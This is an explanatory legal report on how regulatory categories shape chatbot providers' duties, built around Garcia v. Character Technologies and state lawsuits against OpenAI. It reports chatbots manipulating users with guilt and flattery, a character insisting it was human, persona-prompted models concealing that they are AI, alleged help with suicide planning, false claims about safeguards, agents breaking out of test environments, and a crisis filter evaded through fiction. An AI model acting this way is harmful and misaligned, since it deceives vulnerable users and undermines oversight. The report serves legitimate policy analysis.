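# How legal categories set the duties of chatbot providers

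## How a legal category creates duties, and the eight duties compared here

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, which users can put to any task. Companion chatbots can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user, and some companies sell them for that purpose. The two kinds overlap in practice. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) observe in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that people also use ChatGPT and Claude for social support and as a kind of therapy.

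Under US and EU law, what a chatbot's provider owes its users depends on the chatbot's regulatory category. The provider is the company that develops the chatbot or offers it under its own name. A regulatory category is a class defined by law, such as medical device, that carries a fixed set of duties. A single chatbot might count as entertainment, consumer software, a medical device, a stand-in for a licensed professional, assistive technology for disabled people, an essential service, or a companion chatbot under a statute written specifically for such chatbots. In some categories, the provider must have evidence of safety before anyone may use the product, while in others it has almost no duties until someone gets hurt.

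The differences matter for AI alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides into specifying how AI systems should act and ensuring that they comply. Law can affect alignment when engineers build legal rules into the model or when the state regulates the company that makes it. Regulatory categories work in the second way, so they affect the model only through what they make the company do. For example, a duty to test how the model answers a suicidal user may change its conversations a good deal, while a duty to register a business address does not change them. The alignment-relevant duties are those that concern the model's behaviour or how the provider tests and corrects it.

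### The parts of a category

US medical device law is a useful example because it has every part that a legal category can have. It defines a device as, roughly, a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body, as a drug does. The trigger, the fact that puts a given product inside the definition, is the product's intended use. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

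According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, before selling a device a manufacturer must register its establishment, list the device and, unless an exemption applies, wait for the agency's decision. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. Most of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Both are forms of premarket review, in which a regulator or an approved body checks the evidence before the product may go on sale. Postmarket monitoring is the checking of a product's performance and harms once people are using it. The manufacturer must report any incident in which the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, along with certain malfunctions.

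A law can also require care before sale without any outside review. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers a broad range of consumer products, requires companies to sell only safe ones. The manufacturer must carry out its own risk analysis, write it up and keep the file for ten years. The authorities may ask to see the file, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the first sale. If the product later proves dangerous, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it and tell consumers and the authorities.

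The last part is the remedy, which is what happens when a provider breaches a duty. A regulator may order a recall or seek a fine. A statute may also contain a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under it themselves. Without that right, the duty's effect depends largely on whether officials are willing to enforce it.

Product liability consists almost entirely of remedies for harm. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning, and no one approves anything beforehand. In the United States, Knox and colleagues expect plaintiffs to argue that a company designed its companion carelessly, that the companion is a defective product, or that the company failed to warn of risks such as addictiveness. These claims belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which offers little to people whose injury is purely emotional.

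EU law will soon be more generous to claimants. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, covers AI and other software, and extends compensation to psychological harm, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December that year.

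### Four kinds of trigger

A legal category's trigger mostly determines which chatbots it covers. Legislators have used at least four kinds of trigger, all of which are easier to see in simpler products.

The trigger in EU device law is the maker's stated purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wooden popsicle stick, which is a food accessory but would be a medical device if the maker sold it for holding down a patient's tongue. A provider has a lot of control over such a trigger because it writes its own advertising and terms of use. But regulators may reassess a product whose behaviour repeatedly contradicts its declared purpose. Under the US rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as the maker's claims, can show what the maker intends.

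Advertising matters much less for electric bicycles in California, where the legal category depends on what the product does. A two-wheeler whose motor assists a pedalling rider beyond 28 miles per hour, or runs on the throttle alone beyond 20, is a moped or motorcycle even if the shop sold it as an e-bike. The rider then needs a licence, insurance and registration. The California Attorney General's *Too Fast, Too Furious* (2026), a consumer alert, adds that an owner who modifies a lawful e-bike to go faster may make it a motorcycle under the law. Providers update their models far more often than riders modify their bikes. If a legal category depended on a capability, such as the ability to sustain a relationship, an update could move a chatbot into that category without anyone having considered the legal effect.

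The Belgian economics ministry, FPS Economy, lists soap that looks and smells like food among products that children may swallow by mistake, along with candles and wax fruit. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, authorities consider whether a product's appearance is likely to lead people to use it in a way its designer did not intend. A product counts as dangerous if people are likely to confuse it with food and it is harmful in the mouth. The soap does not legally become food, but its legal position changes because of what a reasonable user would believe about it, even if the maker meant no harm. Utah has applied the same idea to chatbots. Knox and colleagues report that its law on mental health chatbots applies where "a reasonable person would believe" that the chatbot can provide therapy.

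A trigger can also depend on how many people a supplier serves. *Information about Public Water Systems*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines a public water system as one that supplies drinking water to at least 15 connections, or to an average of at least 25 people on 60 or more days a year, whether it is publicly or privately owned. A well that supplies one farmhouse falls below this threshold and is left to its owner. A supplier can therefore enter the category just by growing, without changing its product or how it describes that product.

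### Classes within a category, and categories that overlap

Marsfeldt and colleagues distinguish qualification, which determines whether a product is in a category, from classification, which determines its class within that category. Classification can matter more, because the duties attached to a medical device vary widely by class. Most devices in the FDA's Class I need no premarket notification, while most in Class III need full approval. In the EU, makers certify Class I devices themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence for devices in Class IIa and above. Similarly, anyone in California may ride a Class 1 or Class 2 e-bike, but a Class 3 rider must be at least 16 and wear a helmet. A provider might therefore accept a category if its product falls in the lowest class, but redesign the product to stay out of a higher one.

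Several categories can also apply to one product. Antidandruff shampoo is a cosmetic because it cleans the hair and a drug because it treats dandruff, as the FDA's *Is It a Cosmetic, a Drug, or Both?* explains, and it must meet the rules for both. Overlapping rules do not always all apply in full. The General Product Safety Regulation, for instance, covers only risks that more specific EU safety law does not. Being in one category can also place a product in another. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a health chatbot in Europe may be subject to medical device law, data protection law and the AI Act together, and an AI device of Class IIa or above automatically counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

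### The eight duties

To compare such different categories by a common standard, this report uses its own list of eight duties, given below. No statute contains the list, and no legislature set out to satisfy it, so a law that omits half of the duties may still serve its drafters' aims well.

| Duty | What it asks of the provider | Why it bears on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and what its limits are | People cannot judge how far to trust an answer if they mistake its source |
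| No manipulation | Keep the model from pressuring users or fostering dependence | A model that holds people in conversation against their own interest is pursuing the wrong goal |
| Crisis response | Have the model recognise danger and bring in human help | Doing literally what a user asks can be the worst response to someone in danger |
| Calibrated answers within scope | Match the model's confidence to its accuracy, and keep to subjects that the provider has tested | A fluent wrong answer misleads more than an admission of doubt |
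| Testing before release | Examine behaviour under the conditions of real use | A written specification does not show whether the model follows it |
| Monitoring and change control | Watch for harm, report incidents and test again when the model changes | One update can alter the model's behaviour towards every user at once |
| Equal access | Make the chatbot usable by disabled people, and avoid over-refusal, the refusal of requests that it could safely and usefully have met | Turning away a safe request is also a failure to act as intended, and it costs most to people with few alternatives |
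| Continuity | Keep the service dependable, and give notice and a way out when it ends | A user's interests extend beyond the current reply to the months in which she relies on the service |

The table omits privacy, although Kolt and colleagues count leaking private information among the failings of current systems. In the EU, data protection law applies to nearly every chatbot whatever its category, so it does little to distinguish the categories.

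An experiment suggests that disclosure, seemingly the easiest of the eight duties, is harder than it appears. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) put questions about knowledge and expertise to sixteen open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses. When they were instructed to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a musician or a small business owner, the figure fell to 36.2%, and some models made up surgical residencies. The instructions explicitly assigned a human career, and no question directly asked "are you an AI?", so the fall partly reflects obedience to the instructions. But a provider who gives a chatbot a professional character creates the same situation.

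The wording of the instructions strongly affected disclosure. In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon role, telling the models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. To meet the duty to test, a provider therefore has to run its tests with the instructions that will be in place when customers use the chatbot, because good results from the bare model are weak evidence of how a character built on it will behave.

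Manipulation has been found in products already in use. When users say goodbye to popular companion apps, the apps commonly respond with guilt appeals or hints of what the user will miss, according to an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues that Knox and colleagues cite. Flattery is a subtler form of manipulation. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Testing had missed the fault, and people were already using the new version when the company noticed it, which is the practical argument for monitoring. The same tendency makes a model less well calibrated, since agreeing with a mistaken user produces a wrong answer that the model might otherwise have avoided. Fanous and colleagues, also cited by Knox and colleagues, found sycophantic behaviour in about 58% of the interactions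 they tested, including on medical questions.

Crisis response is hard to ensure with a simple filter. Knox and colleagues describe a user who got around chatbot referrals to suicide prevention services by presenting his plans as a story.

The duty of continuity may matter for safety, though it can seem the furthest from alignment. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies. Because chatbots talk back, they can presumably inspire at least as much attachment. Knox and colleagues advise companies to publish a plan for a product's end on the day they launch it. They also describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people who have bonded with an AI system may be unwilling to switch it off even when they believe it is dangerous. Their argument is speculative, as they acknowledge, but it gives a safety reason for planning endings early.

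The duties can conflict. Withdrawing a harmful model is sound change control, but it breaks continuity for everyone who relied on that model. A chatbot that raises the alarm at any mention of medication will catch more emergencies but also turn away many people with harmless questions.

### Dana

The cases that follow involve an invented user, Dana. She is 19 and has dyslexia and diagnosed depression. She uses a general-purpose chatbot to read her letters and write replies. Every evening she talks to it as a friend. One night she tells it that she has stopped taking her medication and asks whether that is safe.

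The question is ordinary but hard to answer well. Stopping an antidepressant abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms and let the depression return, so easy reassurance would be wrong. A flat refusal would leave her alone with the problem at night. The model has to find out whether she is in danger, tell her plainly what it cannot judge, and direct her to a prescriber or pharmacist, or to emergency help if she needs it. After months of friendly talk, she will probably give its answer more weight than the provider planned for. She also relies on the model to read her letters, so if the provider responds to the risk by closing her account, she loses that help too.

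Dana's provider makes no medical claims for the chatbot, which probably keeps it outside any category that depends on stated purpose. A category based on what the chatbot does might cover it as a companion. It is debatable whether a reasonable person would take its reply for professional advice, and the answer may depend on how it phrased its last hundred replies. Dana is also just old enough to be an adult, so rules that protect only minors don't cover her.

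## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the chatbot as entertainment

Classifying a chatbot as entertainment gives its provider some of the lightest duties of any legal category. In the United States, it also limits the duties that legislators can add later, because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects games and films as well as newspapers. A state can set safety standards for toasters, but courts would probably strike down a safety standard for film scripts. Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, argued before a federal court in Florida that its chatbots should get the same protection as films and games.

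### Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

On Character.AI, users talk with "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or roles such as a job interviewer. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, which had declined to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Shazeer later told the court that he had left Google to show what the technology could do through "an entertainment application".

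Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother's statement to a US Senate subcommittee, describes what followed and includes the main court papers as attachments. The judge had to accept the complaint's allegations as true at that stage, and no jury ever tested them. According to the complaint, Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew to his room, left the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked Daenerys what she would say if he came home to her right then, and the chatbot urged him to do it. Moments later he fatally injured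 himself, and he died an hour after that.

Garcia testified that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help. She sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers and had deceived users.

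In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the whole case. In its motion, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company conceded that the technology was novel but called the legal principles "long settled". It argued that Garcia's claims "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users. It relied on a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed similar suits against media companies. Futurism noted that the company linked the case to earlier campaigns against violent video games and music.

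### What the judge decided, and how the case ended

Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead in May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, although litigants normally cannot assert other people's rights. Conway likened the company's position to that of a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had let challenge a sales law on behalf of young male customers. She added in a footnote that the chatbot has no rights of its own because it is not a person.

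The company fared worse on whether its users were receiving speech. It had compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which are protected. Conway replied that it had not explained how they were alike. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the company had not said why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that generates a chatbot's text.) She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Her ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested, because she did not hold that the output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the defence again with evidence.

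Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since only products can give rise to a product liability claim. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and a federal appeals court had declined to do so for *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

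The claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices also survived. On negligence, Conway reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they could control that risk. She dismissed only the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

The case settled before trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed Garcia's agreement with the company, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of an incomplete record, which other courts may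 find persuasive but need not follow.

### The case for treating chatbot output as speech

The leading precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. The ban therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. California had to show that it was pursuing a compelling interest and restricting no more speech than necessary. It failed largely because its studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, not that the games caused harm.

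A Character.AI conversation has characters, dialogue, a plot of sorts and constant interaction. Because it is made entirely of words, it looks more like traditional speech than most video games do. The argument is that if violent games are protected, it would be odd not to protect an improvised love story.

The lack of a human author does not necessarily defeat this argument, because the First Amendment also protects the audience. Courts have long recognised a right to receive speech. In a brief quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company contended that the right to receive speech applies "regardless of its source". A reader who is denied a text loses the same thing whether a novelist or a machine wrote it. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, adds that people are involved on both sides of the exchange,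 since developers make expressive choices when they design the chatbot and users choose the words of their prompts.

Another argument is practical. If chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, a legislature could dictate its politics. One defender of protection, interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, imagined a law under which chatbots could acknowledge only two genders. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them to find information, so a government with that power could greatly influence what its citizens read. This seems the most persuasive argument for protection, though it applies more strongly to general-purpose chatbots than to romantic role-play with a fictional character, as in *Garcia*.

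### The replies

Opponents first respond that nobody intends what a chatbot says. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in Garcia that language models lack human intent and expressive purpose because they generate text by applying statistical methods to training data. The clinic added that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author, and that free-speech law could do the same.

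Conway found some support for this in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett thought an algorithm written to remove posts favouring a particular position carries out its owner's expressive choice. She was less sure this holds when a company uses an AI tool that lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second example.

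Under Barrett's distinction, a company that writes down detailed principles and trains its model to follow them can say that the model's answers carry out human choices. A company that trains its model on whatever keeps people talking has a weaker claim to be expressing anything. The carefully aligned model would therefore get more protection from legislation than the careless one. That might be tolerable, but a company could also deliberately train a character to be jealous and possessive, then defend the jealousy as its own creative choice.

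The other reply is that the lawsuit attacks the app's design, which leaves the speech question open. Garcia complained that the company did not verify ages, gave users no way to report problems or to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. The company could fix the first three without changing any dialogue. The mannerisms are harder to classify, because they include both a pretence of typing, which is a feature of the interface, and stammers and "uhm", which are words. Much of the harm that Garcia described also came through what Daenerys said. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but one could argue the same about the violence in a game and its graphics engine.

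FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, suggests that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope". Even so, the ruling's most useful part is its distinction between design and ideas, because it lets a court address a missing age check without first deciding what a language model is.

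The same line would divide the eight duties. Legislators could probably defend a duty to test, to monitor or to give notice before closing a service, since none of these prescribes what the chatbot says. The duties on manipulation, crisis response and calibrated answers, which most directly concern alignment, do govern what it says, and they would be much harder to defend if its output is speech. Still, preventing suicide is plainly a compelling interest, and a state with better evidence of harm than California had in *Brown* might pass strict scrutiny. The First Amendment also does not protect fraud, incitement or obscenity, whoever or whatever produces them.

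This restriction comes from American law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects free expression but allows proportionate limits on it, so a provider gains less there by describing its chatbot as entertainment.

### Rulings since May 2025

No court appears to have settled the question since. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had given no definitive guidance. That October, in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, one victim's widow told a federal court that the company could not use the First Amendment as a shield, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No court seems to have decided a constitutional challenge to a chatbot statute either. The nearest case is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a Minnesota law against software that undresses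 people in photographs. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) complains that the judge ruled against xAI, citing the almost three months it had waited to sue.

Social media cases offer some hints, but they are mixed. In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds and described a personalised feed for minors as a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A companion chatbot that learns to reflect its user's moods might be a mirror in the same sense. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a chatbot composes its own sentences, while a feed only arranges what other people have written.

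States have had more trouble when they tried to make companies display warnings. A federal judge blocked such a law in Colorado in 2025, and NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, relies on that decision in its challenge to a similar law in Minnesota. NetChoice also sued New York over warning messages in November 2026. Requiring disclosure also compels speech, so companies can challenge it on that ground. A plain notice that the user is talking to an AI should be easier to defend than a contested health warning, because courts give states more room to require uncontroversial facts in commerce.

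### What entertainment law requires

US entertainment law mainly leaves age ratings to the industry. For video games, the Entertainment Software Rating Board assigns an age category and short content descriptions such as "Blood" or "Sexual Themes". The scheme is voluntary, although the big console makers and many retailers require it. App stores have their own ratings, based largely on a questionnaire the developer fills in. Some European countries go further. In Germany, for example, shops are legally required to follow the age labels on boxed games.

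An age rating works well for a film because the film is the same at every showing. A chatbot generates its material after it has been rated, and the material differs for each user. On Character.AI, users also create many of the characters. The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, so Sewell was old enough for it the whole time he used it.

Truthful advertising is the one firm legal duty. The Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer laws forbid all companies, including game publishers, to deceive customers. Garcia's deception claim survived because she alleged that many characters, when asked, "insist that they are real people". In principle this duty covers the model's own statements, but only false ones that matter to customers, so it doesn't cover a companion that manipulates users without saying anything false.

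Entertainment law imposes part of one of the eight duties, disclosure, and almost nothing else. Companies have done more under pressure from parents and prosecutors. By early 2026, both Character.AI and Meta had barred minors from their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, though no rating rule required it. Legislators still treat games leniently. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, exempts game characters that discuss only the game.

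### "Everything is made up"

Character.AI has long displayed a reminder that everything its characters say is made up. Other companies put "for entertainment purposes only" in their terms of use. If users took these notices seriously, the entertainment label would at least describe how they treat the product.

There is reason to doubt that they do. Sewell wrote in his journal that he and Daenerys were both depressed when they were apart, and the complaint alleges that he believed she was real. Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company in January 2026, alleges that the app exploits children's "inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends,'" according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). These claims come from people suing the company, and most adult users presumably know that they are talking to software.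 Garcia also cited press reports that users average more than two hours a day on the app, but that alone proves little, since people watch television for as long without believing it is real.

Users who believe a disclaimer can still become attached to a character, just as readers grieve for characters they know are fictional. The Daenerys character also asked Sewell to stay faithful to it, which does not happen with a character in a novel. The disclaimer is a line of small print at the top of the screen, and the character contradicts it by insisting, in reply to a direct question, that it is human. In Diep's experiment, models given a professional role often failed to disclose that they were AI, so a provider cannot assume that a character's answers will agree with the disclaimer.

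The notice is nearly useless as a guide to accuracy because it applies equally to the chatbot's true and false statements. People don't normally rely on fiction for practical facts, such as how much medicine to give a child. But they do ask chatbots real questions in the middle of a story, and then act on the answers.

### Dana's question as entertainment

Dana's provider does not market its chatbot as a game, but suppose its terms of use said "for entertainment purposes only". Dana is 19, so an age rating would not affect her. A content description might mention mature themes, but it would not help her decide about an antidepressant. The provider would have no duty to test how the model answers her, to make it detect signs that she may be in danger, or to make it suggest a pharmacist. It would only have to avoid misrepresenting the chatbot in its advertising. The label might fit her evening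 conversations, but it would not fit her use of the chatbot to read real letters or to decide about real medication.

If the model's reply was that stopping was fine and Dana came to harm, she could sue, but Conway's distinction between design and ideas would work against her. The harm would come from wrong advice, and courts have been reluctant to treat wrong advice in a publication as a defective product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. Dana would have a stronger argument that the design was defective because the system builds up months of intimacy but has no procedure for a user in trouble. Her lawyers would still have to show that the missing procedure, and not just the sentence she read, caused the injury.

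## State suits against OpenAI: the chatbot as consumer software

The duty to advertise truthfully requires much more of a company that sells its chatbot as safe and useful than of an entertainment company. Since June 2026, nine US states have sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. The states rely mainly on general consumer law, which covers almost anything a company sells.

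That law has two branches. Deception and unfairness law holds a provider to what it tells customers and forbids certain practices that injure them. Product liability depends on whether a safer design was available and whether the warnings were adequate. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the cases described here, so the claims below about ChatGPT's conduct are allegations unless OpenAI has admitted them.

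### Raine v. OpenAI and the Florida suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office repeats their allegations that the chatbot helped Adam plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign of the plan where he hoped someone would find it.

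*Raine* is mainly a product liability case. The parents claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and did not warn of the danger. Besides damages, they want a court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, pointed out that its terms required minors to have a parent's consent, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

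On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Its ten counts use both branches of consumer law. Four fall under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the rest include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The state describes suicides, shootings by people who had consulted ChatGPT, and users whom ChatGPT drew into delusions. Much of this repeats press reports and other plaintiffs' lawsuits. Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and collecting young children's data without parental consent. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida also asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case runs.

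### The eight suits of October 2026

Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced her suit as one over "Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT". According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends. If true, this is closer to manipulation than to misleading advertising.

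The other states make similar claims under their own statutes. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists several of these statutes.

| State | Legal basis | Notable allegation or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Consumer fraud law | ChatGPT discourages some teenagers from confiding in other people |
| Arkansas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | OpenAI should stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work |
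| Idaho and Montana | Consumer protection law | OpenAI made misleading statements about safety |
| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | ChatGPT lacks proper warnings and restrictions, particularly for minors |
| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | OpenAI harmed children and deceived their parents |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to feign compassion |
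| West Virginia | Consumer protection law | ChatGPT has no age verification and no guardrails for conversations about suicide |

All eight states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Arkansas, which asks for the most, wants not only the halt to testing but also a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. A county court would have to decide whether a model meets that standard. Arkansas supports the request with incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. Courts generally fit their orders to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, however, and a judge may find little connection between those incidents and what customers believed about a chatbot.

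The attorneys general chose separate suits over a joint one. Iowa's Brenna Bird explained that this lets each state use its own consumer fraud act, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wants Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Kris Kobach of Kansas called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 AI bills and committees had voted on few of them. OpenAI had some notice of the states' concerns, since Bird had joined a bipartisan letter ten months earlier demanding better chatbot safeguards from OpenAI and other companies (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

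OpenAI answers that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It told Levy that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm and violence, that all users get reminders to take breaks, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. It also wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The average is weak evidence, because the lawsuits concern a minority of users who talked to ChatGPT for hours. But West Virginia's claim that there are no guardrails looks exaggerated. Florida itself acknowledges that OpenAI introduced some parental controls in September 2025, but objects that they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

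### What deception and unfairness law forbids

Florida's courts define a deceptive act as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The wording of a promise therefore matters. OpenAI has described safety as "core to our mission", which a court might dismiss as puffery, a vague boast that no reasonable customer relies on. Its claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to test and therefore riskier for the company.

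A chatbot can also make false statements about its own safeguards. According to the Florida complaint, ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who later died by suicide, that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent attempt, but it did not alert them when he gave such plans. If a court treats the model's statements as the company's own, deception law requires a provider to train its model to describe its safeguards accurately. Florida also argues that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics by using "I" and emotive language. This stretches the theory much further, because most adults know that software can say "I" without being human.

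A practice can be unfair without any false statement, so unfairness law could cover manipulation that deception law alone would miss. Under the test that Florida cites, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Florida argues that the chatbot's dangers outweigh any benefit of having it at all, which is difficult to defend because so many people use it for ordinary work. A court could more sensibly weigh the harm from a single feature, such as a memory that draws users into longer conversations, against that feature's benefits.

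### What product liability asks

Product liability concerns a product's design rather than its marketing. Courts use two main tests to judge a design, and Florida pleads both. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and courts often compare it with a reasonable alternative design. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

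The alternative design is the weakest part of Florida's complaint. The state proposes a ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features" and suggests that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists, but it doesn't say how the design should change. A more useful proposal would specify the change and show by experiment that it prevents the harm without making the model much worse at everything else. Such evidence is unusually easy to produce for software, because an engineer can run two versions of a model on the same conversations and count the failures.

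### How the law would treat three faults

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The Florida complaint describes Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told him he needed a paid subscription to continue the work, and he bought one. Nebraska treats the agreeable manner as part of the deception, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). A claim of unfairness fits better, since the alleged injury comes from how the model behaves toward people.

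In a product liability case, the plaintiff could offer a less sycophantic version of the same model as the alternative design. OpenAI supplied one when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. But the company had released that update in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so its admission about the update does not explain what the model had told him.

Weak crisis handling is mainly a design question. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT kept talking to him when it should have stopped, and OpenAI says that the chatbot repeatedly referred him to help. Both could be true, because a model can give out a hotline number many times and still answer the next harmful question. The remedy is also disputed. Ending every conversation about self-harm would be a clear, testable rule, but it would leave a suicidal person alone. Under deception law, the only question would be whether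 OpenAI had described its crisis safeguards accurately. If a company had promised no safeguards, a state would have to show that the omission misled people or that the practice was unfair.

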